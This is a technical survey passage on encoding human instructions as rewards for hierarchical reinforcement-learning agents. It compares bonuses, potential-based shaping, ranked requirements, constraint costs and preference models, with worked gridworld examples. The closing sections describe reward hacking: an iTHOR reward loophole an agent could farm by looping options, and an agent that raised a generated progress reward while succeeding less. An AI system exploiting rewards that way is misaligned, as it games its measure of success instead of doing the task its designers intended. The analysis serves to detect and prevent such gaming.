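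### How many steps an instruction is worth

In Rescue World, every run that delivers all four packs earns 120 points for them, so complete runs differ only in their step penalties and designed rewards. The published high-level function gives a bonus of 10 points for the requested order, 5 for food-medicine-medicine-food, and none for strict alternation. Qian and colleagues trained this agent without a discount, so each bonus point offsets the penalty for one step. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore switch to alternation if that saves more than ten steps, and to food-medicine-medicine-food if that saves more than five.

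This calculation assumes that the robot earns the bonus once per trip. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reward for single steps, and they define an option's reward as the sum of the step rewards while it runs. Since "deliver food" counts as the previous option only on the first step of a trip for food, the bonus totals 5 points however long the trip takes. If a program kept "deliver food" as the previous option throughout, a six-step trip would earn 30 points, as much as a delivery, and the robot would gain by fetching distant packs.

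The same arithmetic gives very different prices for the other two tasks:

| Task | Bonus lead of the requested order over the best disobedient one | Cost per step | Extra steps the lead can outweigh | Extra steps L2HR's agents took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 5 | 1 | 5 | About 1 |
| iTHOR | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | Over 40, including detours around the stool |
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | About 6 |

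The figures for iTHOR and Kitchen are rough because those agents trained with a discount of 0.99. Even so, the amounts GPT-4o chose made the order of deliveries worth about five steps in one task and dozens in another.

In all three tasks, obeying the instruction reduced the task reward, on average, by much less than the bonus could offset. The high scores for following instructions therefore come from tests in which obedience sacrificed fairly little reward. On a larger map, where finishing the food first might take 20 extra steps, the published Rescue World function would train a robot to disobey.

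### Setting several prices at once

A designer who wants stricter obedience can raise the bonus. With several rules this becomes difficult, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found in an experiment on video-game characters. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. The reward subtracted a fixed penalty on each step that broke a rule. The researchers tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination:

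| Rules | Training runs | Agents that obeyed and also navigated well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interfered with reaching the goal, so all seven penalties got the agent to obey. The lava was in the way of the goal, so the agent still walked through it when penalties were low, and high penalties distracted it from the goal. A finer search might have found a good combination for three rules, but the search already took about a billion simulated steps.

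L2HR's tests had at most two rules, and each had its own level. So the penalty for yellow cells had to be balanced only against the pseudo-reward, and the bonus for order only against the task reward. Two rules at the same level would compete directly, as they did for Roy and colleagues.

### Why shaping terms cancel

Instead of searching for the right price, a designer can use potential-based shaping, which never competes with the task. As in the Progress Reward Model, the extra reward at each step is the discounted change in a score Φ:

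F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a run of T steps that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each score between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs. For example, γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the scores are bounded and γ is below 1, the other term approaches zero as the run gets longer. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so better policies stay better by the same margin.

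The cancellation also works for a high-level policy. When an option lasts k steps, the shaping term is γᵏΦ(state at the end) − Φ(state at the start), and the sum over successive options collapses in the same way. The score can also depend on the previous option, since the high-level state is (o⁻, s).

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply this to scores from a language model. The model divides a task into subgoals, and a learned policy carries them out. For each state, the model estimates how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Φ is this estimate multiplied by a constant c. They argue that no error in these estimates, however large, changes which policies are best. By contrast, a mistake in reward code from Eureka or Text2Reward can make the wrong behaviour the most rewarding.

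### Two gaps in the guarantee

The argument needs some care with tasks that end, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains at the last step. Hounwanou and colleagues check their result on an example with three states and γ = 0.9. Going forward twice ends the task and earns 1 point on the second move, for a return of 0.9. Staying put earns −0.1 per step, for a return of −1 if the agent does it forever. They try four sets of scores, some with values many times larger than the rewards, and going forward remains best each time.

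A fifth set breaks the guarantee. If the final state has a score of −10 and the others have 0, going forward returns 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2, so staying put forever, which returns −1, becomes the better policy. A designer can prevent this by setting every final state's score to zero. This is especially important for an agent like the one in Rescue World, whose runs end and whose high-level policy has no discount to shrink the last term.

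Another gap appears when the subgoal changes, because the published algorithm uses the old subgoal in both halves of F, even on the step that completes it. Suppose c is 5, and the state scores 5 for the completed subgoal and 1 for the next one. The next step subtracts only the 1, so 4 points (before discounting) remain uncancelled. The agent keeps these as a bonus for completing the subgoal, which can change which policy is best. Using the new subgoal in the first half of F would restore the cancellation.

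Hounwanou and colleagues haven't yet tested shaping on a trained agent. They set c to zero in their one training experiment because scoring states would have taken about two language model calls per step. In the same experiment, the model proposed subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again", which didn't match the phrases the completion checker looked for, such as "pick up". In three runs, the agent never advanced past its first subgoal.

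### What shaping cannot ask for

The cancellation also explains why shaping can't enforce a manner of doing the task. Suppose the designer sets Φ to 5 whenever the delivery robot has delivered all packs of one type and none of the other, and to 0 otherwise. With no discount, a robot that finishes the food first gains 5 points on its second delivery and loses them on its third. A robot that alternates between the types neither gains nor loses points from shaping. If alternating takes three fewer steps, it still earns 3 points more than finishing the food first. L2HR's bonus works because no later reward cancels it.

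Shaping can still affect what an agent does in practice. Training is finite, and if two orders are equally good, the robot may settle on whichever one the scores led it to first. But shaping gives it no lasting reason to keep following the instructed order, and if the other order is even one step shorter, that order becomes the better choice.

Shaping therefore suits advice about how to succeed. "You'll need the key before the door" should help an agent learn, but the agent should be free to ignore it if it is wrong. "Finish the food first, even if it takes longer" requires a reward that changes the ranking. A designer can use a bonus to make the requested order best and shaping to help the agent find it.

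### Ranking requirements instead of pricing them

People often know which of their wishes matters most without knowing by how much. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, build rewards from such an ordering. A designer states requirements for a robot and sorts them into safety, target and comfort. The system translates each group into a reward, but the target reward depends on the safety reward, and the comfort reward depends on both. A simple formula with this property, for scores S, T and C that are each 0 or 1, is

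S + S·T + S·T·C

An unsafe run scores 0 whatever else it achieves. A safe run that misses its target scores 1, however comfortable it is, and one that meets it scores at least 2.

Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS on eight simulated robotics benchmarks. They report that it learned faster than earlier methods and scored better on a measure consistent with the ranking, without hand-tuned weights. They also transferred policies to small racing cars without adapting the policies to the real vehicles. In their tests, comfort requirements improved the behaviour when they were compatible with safety and the target, and had no effect when they conflicted.

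For the delivery robot, staying off yellow cells could be the safety requirement, delivering every pack the target, and finishing one type of pack first the comfort requirement. The robot can take a longer route to keep to that order if the target is "deliver every pack", but it would drop the order to save a single step if the target is "deliver every pack as fast as possible". A ranking removes the need for a numerical weight, but someone still has to decide whether speed ranks above or below the order.

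HPRS also uses potential-based shaping to turn infrequent rewards into rewards at every step. Berducci and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged. By the cancellation argument, a comfort requirement can change the best policy only if the original, infrequent reward already includes it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* presents HERON, which applies a ranking to whole runs. The designer lists signals that the environment can measure, in order of importance. A decision tree then compares two runs on the most important signal and moves down the list to settle ties. Suppose the list for the delivery robot is packs delivered, yellow cells crossed with a pack, changes of type, and steps:

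| | Packs delivered | Yellow cells crossed with a pack | Changes of type | Steps | Total under L2HR's high-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 41 | 120 − 41 + 5 = 84 |
| Run B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 120 − 60 + 10 = 70 |

The tree ranks run B higher because the runs tie on the first two signals and B changes type only once. L2HR's reward is 14 points higher for run A because B takes 19 more steps and its order earns only 5 more points.

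HERON fits a reward model to the tree's verdicts, much as Motif fits one to a language model's comparisons, and trains the agent on the learned reward. This makes the ranking less strict. The verdict is the same whether two runs differ by one yellow cell or by ten, so the comparisons don't determine how large the penalty for a cell should be. An agent that maximises the learned reward could still find a run in which enough saved steps make up for a crossing. The paper reports strong agents on a variety of difficult tasks, with gains in sample efficiency and robustness.

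Rankings match common phrases such as "above all" and "if you can", but HPRS and HERON don't start from such phrases. A designer has to supply the requirements or signals and rank them, and a program has to measure each one. A language model might extract the order from an instruction more reliably than it can guess a bonus.

### Constraint costs and the price they imply

Some instructions set a limit: never, at most twice, no more than 1% of the time. A *constrained Markov decision process* represents such limits separately from the reward. It adds one or more constraint costs, which the agent counts separately, and a maximum for each. With J_R for the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C for its expected total cost and d for the maximum, the problem is to

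maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Most methods turn this back into an ordinary reward with the help of a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a price per unit of cost that changes during training. The agent learns from the reward R − λC. After each round, the algorithm compares the cost with the limit and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

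Suppose a short cut through two yellow cells saves the loaded robot four steps, as before, and the limit is an average of 0.1 cells per run. The short cut pays as long as the price is below 2 points per cell. With η = 0.5, training might go like this:

| Run | Price per cell at the start | Robot's route | Cells crossed | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short cut | 2 | +0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | Short cut | 2 | +0.95 |
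| 3 | 1.90 | Short cut | 2 | +0.95 |
| 4 | 2.85 | Goes round | 0 | −0.05 |

The penalty then falls by 0.05 per run until it drops below 2 and the robot takes the short cut again. Over many runs, this happens once in 20, an average of exactly 0.1 cells per run. Nobody had to work out that 2 was the right penalty for this map. If the short cut saved 40 steps, the penalty would climb to about 20, and the robot would obey the limit just as often. Under L2HR's fixed penalty of 5 points per cell, the same change would make the robot disobey.

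A limit on an average still allows violations in individual runs. In the example, the robot crosses two cells in one run out of 20, which is acceptable if the cells only wear the wheels, but not if they are mined. "Never" requires a limit of zero. The penalty then never falls, and if some crossing is unavoidable, it keeps rising, and eventually the robot does best by leaving the packs where they are.

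### Limits as frequencies

Using a limit means choosing a threshold instead of a weight, which helps only if people can choose the threshold sensibly. Roy and colleagues note that earlier researchers sometimes had to train an unconstrained agent first to find the typical total cost. They avoid this by using a cost that is 1 when the agent shows a certain behaviour and 0 when it doesn't. The average cost is then the share of steps with that behaviour, so "off the lava 99% of the time" becomes a limit of 0.01.

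Such a cost is also easy to reverse, since the designer can require a behaviour, like looking at the marker, by counting the steps without it. With ordinary rewards, switching from a penalty to a bonus can have side effects, because an agent can collect more bonuses by prolonging the episode or avoid further penalties by ending it early.

However, measuring the share of steps can fail to capture what a person means. A delivery robot that crosses two yellow cells in a 40-step run spends 5% of its steps there. It could reduce this to 1% by taking the same route and then standing still for 160 steps. The task reward's 1-point penalty per step discourages this, but a limit on the number of crossings per run would rule it out.

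Several limits can also lead the agent to neglect the task. When a behaviour takes a long time to learn, its multiplier can grow large enough to make training unstable. Roy and colleagues therefore scale the multipliers and the weight on the main reward so that they add up to 1. If the agent is violating many limits, this leaves almost no weight for the task. They address this by making success on the task a constraint as well, so that its weight can also rise.

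*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a fixed multiplier and leaves an adjustable one to future work. It combines the multiplier with potential-based shaping to stop an agent from exploiting a flawed measure of cleaning. The agent therefore learns from a penalty of constant size, as it does under L2HR. The paper adds a mathematical link, specific to its environment, between a cap on the cost and how well the agent does on the true objective.

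### Limits written in words

Roy and colleagues express each cost in code. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, learn costs from text, including rules that depend on the whole history of a run. They wrote more than 200 rules of four kinds:

| Kind | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Quantitative | Don't cross lava more than five times |
| Sequential | Once you have stepped in water, don't touch lava |
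| Relational | Stay at least 0.25 away from the hazard |
| Mathematical | You have 20 health points; lava takes 3 and grass takes 2; don't die |

Their system, TTCT, learns to recognise violations as follows:

1. An agent moves at random, and a program describes what happened by filling in text templates. This produces pairs of a run and a rule that the run broke on its last step.
2. One neural network encodes the run and another encodes the rule, each as a vector. Training brings the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.
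3. A further training term makes the rule match the run at the step of the violation and not at earlier steps.
4. When the similarity between the run so far and the rule passes a threshold, TTCT reports a violation, with a cost of 1.

On held-out pairs, it caught 98% of violations. About 19% of the violations it reported were false alarms.

An agent learns little from a cost that arrives only when it breaks a rule. Under the rule "once you have stepped in water, don't touch lava", touching lava is a violation only because the agent stepped in water earlier. TTCT therefore spreads a cost over the earlier steps too. One small network predicts a total cost from the text of the rule, and another predicts a cost for each step, giving more weight to steps whose encoding is similar to the rule's. Training makes the step costs add up to the predicted total. Neither prediction is checked against an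 external measurement, so the similarities largely determine how the cost is divided among the steps.

In the published examples, the penalties are assigned sensibly. Under a rule with health points, stepping on lava brings a larger penalty than stepping on grass. Under a limit of eight lava steps, the eighth brings the largest penalty, because one more would break the rule.

Dong and colleagues tested TTCT on a grid with lava, water and grass, and on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal. Each episode ended as soon as the agent broke its rule. They trained agents with three constrained learning algorithms, once with TTCT's costs and once with the true cost from hand-written checks. The figures are the shares of episodes with a violation:

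| Algorithm | Grid, true cost | Grid, TTCT | Robot, true cost | Robot, TTCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | 26% | 19% |
| CPPO-PID | 40% | 28% | 35% | 11% |
| FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | 41% | 10% |

An agent that ignored the rules broke them in 88% of episodes on the grid and in 32% with the robot. TTCT's costs led to fewer violations than the true cost in all six comparisons, with similar or higher task reward.

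A learned cost can do better than the true one here because it also penalises steps that lead up to a violation. When the researchers removed the costs on earlier steps, violations rose in five of the six cases, for example from 28% to 56% with PPO-Lagrangian on the grid. They didn't compare TTCT with hand-written costs that also penalise earlier steps, so the results are better evidence for spreading the cost than for learning it from text. The violation rates are also far too high for a rule that people mean strictly, since even the best agent on the grid broke its rule in more than a quarter of episodes.

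Penalising earlier steps can also discourage behaviour that the rule allows. Stepping in water is harmless if the agent then avoids lava. For the delivery robot, the rule could be "after delivering food, don't fetch medicine while food is waiting". Delivering food makes a violation possible, but the task requires it, so a penalty on that step would discourage the robot from doing its task. Unlike shaping terms, these penalties don't cancel out, so they can change which policy is best.

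TTCT still needs a program that recognises events, because that program produces the descriptions in its training data. After training, TTCT can handle new rules about the same events without further code. It also worked without retraining in a grid with a different layout. Its reliability drops somewhat on very long runs.

### Applying the alternatives to a hierarchical agent

Of these approaches, only L2HR's bonuses and penalties have reported results from a trained hierarchical agent. The framework of Hounwanou and colleagues has a planner and a controller, but its shaping was switched off during training. In HPRS and HERON, "hierarchical" refers to the ranking of requirements, not to levels of an agent. Dong and colleagues trained single-level policies.

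In a two-level agent, the penalty that enforces a limit would have to be part of the reward at every level that makes a relevant choice. In the two-depot example, reaching the near depot takes four steps and crosses two yellow cells, while reaching the far one takes eight steps and crosses none. If the limit applies only to the low-level policy, the high-level policy keeps choosing the near depot, which the robot can't reach without crossing yellow cells. The penalty per yellow cell, λ, then keeps rising until the low-level policy stops making the delivery. If the high-level reward also includes the penalty, the near depot is worth 26 − 2λ and the far one 22, so the robot switches to the far depot once λ passes 2, and λ can settle.

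The choice between these forms depends on what the person means by the instruction:

| What the person might say | Suitable form | What someone still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| "Finish one type first, unless it's much slower" | Bonus | How many steps the order is worth |
| "Try the food first; it's usually easier to reach" | Shaping | A score for progress |
| "Above all, stay off the yellow cells, and keep the types together if you can" | Ranking | Whether speed ranks above or below the order |
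| "Cross at most one yellow cell per trip with a pack" | Limit | Whether it applies to every trip or on average |
| "Never carry a pack through a yellow cell" | Limit of zero | What to do if there is no other way |

The instruction "finish one type before starting the other" could belong in any row except the second. L2HR turns it into a bonus because its prompt calls for a reward function to add to the task reward. The person who gave the instruction does not choose which row applies.

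## Difficulties of turning long-horizon preferences into rewards

After choosing between a bonus, a ranking and a limit, a designer still has to decide what the reward must measure and then check whether it measures what the person meant, and both steps are harder for long tasks.

### Totals across subtasks

Suppose a person tells the delivery robot to spend no more than ten steps in yellow cells over the whole mission. Each of its four deliveries has a short cut that takes four steps through yellow cells and shortens the trip by six steps. Two short cuts use eight of the ten allowed steps, and a third would bring the total to twelve. The best the robot can do within the limit is to take two short cuts, which saves 12 points.

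If the four trips are alike, no fixed penalty per yellow step produces this behaviour. Below 1.5 points per step, every short cut pays, and above 1.5 points none does. With a running count of yellow steps in the state, the penalty can start at the eleventh step. The table shows the robot's gain compared with taking no short cuts:

| Short cuts | Yellow steps | Gain at 1 point per yellow step | Gain at 2 points per yellow step | Gain at 5 points per yellow step after the tenth |
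|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | −6 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | −8 | −6 |

The count needs only twelve values, 0 to 10 and "more than ten". L2HR's prompt forbids the generated function from storing anything between calls, so someone has to add the count to the environment's state.

Two alternatives to keeping a count are less reliable. The map shows how many packs remain, so a reward could permit short cuts on the first two trips only, but this fails when a yellow stretch is longer than expected. A limit with an adjustable penalty controls only the average over many missions. A robot without a count could satisfy it by taking all four short cuts in five missions out of eight and none in the other three, which averages exactly ten yellow steps per mission.

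Even with the count, neither level can apply the rule well alone. The low-level policy chooses the route, but its training for "deliver food" ends when the pack reaches the ground, so it doesn't account for later trips. If its pseudo-reward includes a time penalty, it will take the first two short cuts it meets. Suppose the short cut on the last trip saves 20 steps instead of 6, and the penalty for exceeding the limit is high enough to prevent a third short cut. Taking both short cuts early saves 12 steps, while keeping one for the last trip saves 26. The high-level policy accounts for later trips but can't choose the route. The designer could give it a fast and a safe version of each delivery option, as Dietterich suggests for a related problem, and include the count in its state.

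### Assigning clauses to levels

The pseudocode for L2HR inserts the same specification into the low-level and high-level prompts, but in the experiments, people had already divided the text between the two. A program that divided it automatically could not rely on the wording. In Rescue World, the ordering rule requires the robot to "pick up" the same type of object as it last delivered. "Pick" is the name of a single action, but the rule governs the choice of subtask. The stool rule in iTHOR governs single steps, even though it mentions two subtasks, picking up an egg and putting it down.

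A clause placed at the wrong level either has no effect or interferes with other behaviour. Suppose a program puts the ordering rule in the low-level reward. By the time this reward applies, the high-level policy has already chosen which pack to fetch, and HRDL keeps low-level penalties out of the high-level reward. A small penalty for picking up the wrong type therefore changes nothing, but if the penalty is larger than the pseudo-reward for the pick-up, the robot learns never to complete the option.

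The danger-zone rule fails differently at the high level, where the reward depends on the state in which an option starts and so can't depend on the route that follows. The reward could penalise choosing "deliver food" when yellow cells lie in the way, but the low-level policy would still cross them. If the penalty exceeded the value of a delivery, the robot would stop delivering. L2HR's filters would reject a robot that stops delivering, but not one that delivers and ignores the danger-zone rule.

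A clause's level is better judged by which decision the robot would have to change to obey it than by the clause's vocabulary. The ordering rule affects the choice of the next pack, and the danger-zone rule affects the next move. When two depots are available and one is reachable only through yellow cells, the danger-zone rule also affects the choice of depot, so it belongs at both levels. A language model might be able to apply this test. Parac and Ardon's model wrote correct reward machines much more often when it first split an instruction into parts, though those parts were independent requirements and not levels of an agent.

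### Vague words and missing exceptions

Qian and colleagues specify a distance of 1.5 metres in their instruction to avoid the stool. Otherwise, GPT-4o would have had to choose the distance. Both 0.5 metres and 1.5 metres are reasonable readings of "avoid", but with steps of 25 centimetres, a radius of 0.5 metres covers about 13 grid positions and a radius of 1.5 metres covers about 113.

An exact distance doesn't specify how the penalty should vary within it. GPT-4o's function subtracts 2 points for every step inside the circle, so a step 1.4 metres from the stool gets the same penalty as one that brushes against it. A person worried about a collision would care far more about the second.

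Exceptions are harder to supply in advance because they depend on situations nobody has imagined. In another kitchen, an egg might lie one metre from the stool. The person might want the agent to fetch it anyway, leave it or ask. The instruction doesn't cover this case, so what the agent does depends on whether the penalty happens to exceed the pseudo-reward.

The code generated for iTHOR also shows how a language model resolved an ambiguity. The prompt asked for the weight of alternation to stay below the 10 points for a delivery. GPT-4o's code gave a bonus of 8 for alternating and a penalty of 2 for failing to alternate when it was possible. Both numbers are below 10, but the agent's choice is influenced by the difference between obeying and disobeying, which is 10.

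Some participants in L2HR's rating study failed the comprehension questions, which suggests that people also misread explicit rules, though some of them may not have been paying attention.

Generating several reward functions from one instruction offers a partial check. If eight candidates contain eight different distances, the designer can see that the instruction is vague and ask the person what they meant. Mo measures similar disagreement between versions of a reward term, but has the language model rewrite the uncertain terms, which doesn't reveal what the person wanted. If the model makes the same wrong guess every time, the candidates agree and the check misses the error.

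### Mistakes in rewards written by experts

Having an expert write the reward by hand is not a safe alternative. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. They then observed 30 people trained in the field, mostly graduate students, designing a reward function.

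The task was a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst grid world, in which the agent had 200 steps and a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each one. Participants had an hour to choose the four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four grid.

A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been enough, but 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared its score with that of the best policy for the real goal. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did.

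The main cause was that participants rated each state separately, as 83% of them did at some point. One chose these values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the best state has the highest value and the worst has the lowest. Suppose the food is nine steps away, and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty. It earns 2.7 points on the way, about 10 while eating, and −9 on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 points over 28 steps, compared with 8.4 for staying at the water for the same time.

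Only 30% of participants in the study by Booth and colleagues mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, yet the reward function reported for this participant gives 0.5 points in that state. The function works when food and water are in adjacent corners but fails when they are in opposite corners.

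A designer can easily make the same mistake with a behavioural instruction. They might give the delivery robot 2 points for every step outside the yellow cells, because that is where the robot should be. This bonus outweighs the 1-point penalty for each step, so the robot earns more reward by never finishing.

Booth and colleagues also found that people fit rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least on the easier maps, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by their results under two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. L2HR tries each candidate reward with one algorithm and one discount factor, so these settings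 may affect which candidates it keeps.

These results come from a short session in one small environment. But the participants had only four numbers to choose and a precisely defined goal, whereas people turning a behavioural specification for a long task into a reward usually have more to choose and a less precise goal.

### How people judge part of a long task

Learning a reward from people's comparisons avoids asking them for numbers. With long tasks, people often compare short segments instead of whole runs, and the learning algorithm needs a model of how they choose. The usual model is that they choose by *partial return*, the total reward R within each segment. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability of preferring segment 1 over segment 2 as a function of R₁ − R₂.

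Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by *regret* instead, meaning how far the segment falls short of the best possible decisions. For an environment without randomness,

regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)]

where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a state onward. The probability of preferring segment 1 then depends on regret₂ − regret₁ in place of R₁ − R₂.

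Suppose the delivery robot is ten steps from the depot with a food pack, so V(start) is 30 − 10 = 20. In one six-step segment it walks towards the depot, and in another it walks away. Both have a partial return of −6, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each equally often. The first ends four steps from the depot, where V is 26, so its regret is 20 − (−6 + 26) = 0. The second ends 16 steps away, where V is 14, so its regret is 20 − (−6 + 14) = 12. The regret model predicts that people will almost always choose the first.

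Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to policies that matched people's interests better. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons generated by regret, an algorithm can recover a reward function with the same best policies as the original, which isn't guaranteed when the comparisons are generated by partial return.

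If preferences do follow regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return learns how much worse each action is than the best one and mistakenly treats this as the reward, an error described in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead considers changing how people give preferences so that the preferences fit the model the algorithm assumes. It also notes that partial return remains attractive because it makes learning a reward simpler.

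The two models agree on complete runs that start in the same state, provided the environment has no randomness. They differ mainly on segments, which are often all that people can watch of a long task. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Someone watching a segment of the delivery robot walking towards medicine cannot tell whether it is obeying without knowing what it delivered last, so viewers need the relevant history as well as the segment.

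### Finding rare violations

People who watch a few recordings of a trained agent can easily miss a rare violation. If the robot breaks a rule in 5% of missions, there is an 86% chance that three randomly chosen recordings will show no violation. A viewer would need to watch 59 missions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or 299 if the robot breaks the rule in 1% of missions. The raters in L2HR's study saw four or six short videos, each showing a single agent's run, which is enough to recognise a wrong chopping order but not an occasional lapse.

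Some rules apply only in unusual situations. Suppose a robot must stop when a person crosses its path, which happens in one mission out of 20, and it fails to stop in half of those missions. A viewer would need to watch 119 missions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If researchers instead place a person in the robot's path, five tests give a 97% chance of revealing the fault. Staged tests are much more efficient, but they only cover situations that someone has thought of.

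### Comparing a reward with a ranking of runs

A designer can also test the reward function before training an agent on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduce the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares a person's ranking of recorded runs with the ranking implied by the reward:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

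The coefficient can help choose the size of a bonus. Suppose a person cares first about keeping pack types together and then about speed, and ranks four runs in the order shown. The last three columns give the total under L2HR's high-level reward with different bonuses for fetching the same type again:

| Order of deliveries | Steps | Total, bonus 5 | Total, bonus 15 | Total, bonus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
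| Food, food, medicine, medicine | 45 | 85 | 105 | 115 |
| Food, food, medicine, medicine | 60 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Food, medicine, medicine, food | 41 | 84 | 94 | 99 |
| Food, medicine, food, medicine | 38 | 82 | 82 | 82 |

With a bonus of 5, the reward puts two of the six pairs in the wrong order, for a coefficient of 0.33. A bonus of 15 puts one pair in the wrong order, for 0.67, and a bonus of 20 puts none, for 1. The designer has found a suitable bonus with no training runs and only a ranking from the person.

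Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst world. With only the reward functions and ranked recordings, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when a chart of the rankings was added. Their reported workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. But the researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the task's own score, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when a person's ranking contains mistakes.

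A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), had practitioners write rewards instead of choosing between them. Eleven participants set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when the designer hadn't. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but the groups had only six and five members, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The work was still slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments per participant with the coefficient and 50 without it.

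The researchers therefore developed a version, Soft-TAC, that trains a reward model directly. For each pair of runs, it passes the difference in total reward through a function that levels off at −1 and 1, so one badly mislabelled pair can add only a limited amount to the training loss. The usual loss has no such limit. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, reward models trained with Soft-TAC captured different driving styles more distinctly than those trained with the usual loss. A driving style is a manner of doing a task, so this result is closer to behavioural specifications than the lunar landings are.

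The coefficient is only as informative as the runs that people rank. In the hunger-and-thirst world, scores from 12 varied runs closely matched scores from 1,200. The researchers recommend including qualitatively different behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. The coefficient can't reveal violations that the reward permits, or ways to earn points, if they don't appear in any of the runs.

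### Rewards that agents can exploit

L2HR's published high-level reward function for iTHOR has a loophole. It gives the agent 8 points for setting out for an apple just after dropping an egg, but it doesn't check whether any apples remain. It also counts "drop egg" as the previous option even if the agent's hands were empty.

Suppose the simulator allows the agent to choose these options when they can't succeed, and ends each after 30 steps. Once both apples are in the sink, the agent could choose "drop egg" then "pick apple" over and over. Each round would lose 6 points for time and earn 8. The agents that L2HR kept finished the task, and most alternated correctly, so there is no sign that they used this loop. But a stronger agent, or one that trains for longer, might find it.

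The Kitchen instruction happens to prevent a similar problem because it includes a clause against chopping more ingredients once they are ready. GPT-4o's function subtracts 1 point for each extra one. Without this clause, the agent could earn 0.5 points each time it chopped another tomato and then another onion. Each step subtracts 0.01 points, so each repetition would increase the total reward if it took fewer than 50 steps. A person describing only the desired order would have no particular reason to include the clause.

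Agents can exploit generated rewards. Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that their agent collected more and more reward from GPT-4o's progress function while succeeding less often. Rewarding only changes in progress avoided this, but such potential-based terms can't enforce a preferred order.

If a bonus must change the agent's behaviour, the designer needs another way to stop the agent from collecting it repeatedly. The designer can give the bonus only for a completed delivery, or at most once per object. L2HR's filter on task reward also removes agents that keep collecting the bonus instead of finishing the task, but an agent that exploits the bonus for a while and then finishes may pass the filter.

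Booth and colleagues went further by computing the best policy for each reward on every arrangement of food and water, so their result didn't depend on whether a learning algorithm found the fault. This check is practical for a high-level policy with few states and options, if the designer knows how long each option takes and where it ends. It would find the loop in the iTHOR function if the model included failed options. For larger tasks, Booth and colleagues point to a tool by He and Dragan that looks for environments in which a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer.

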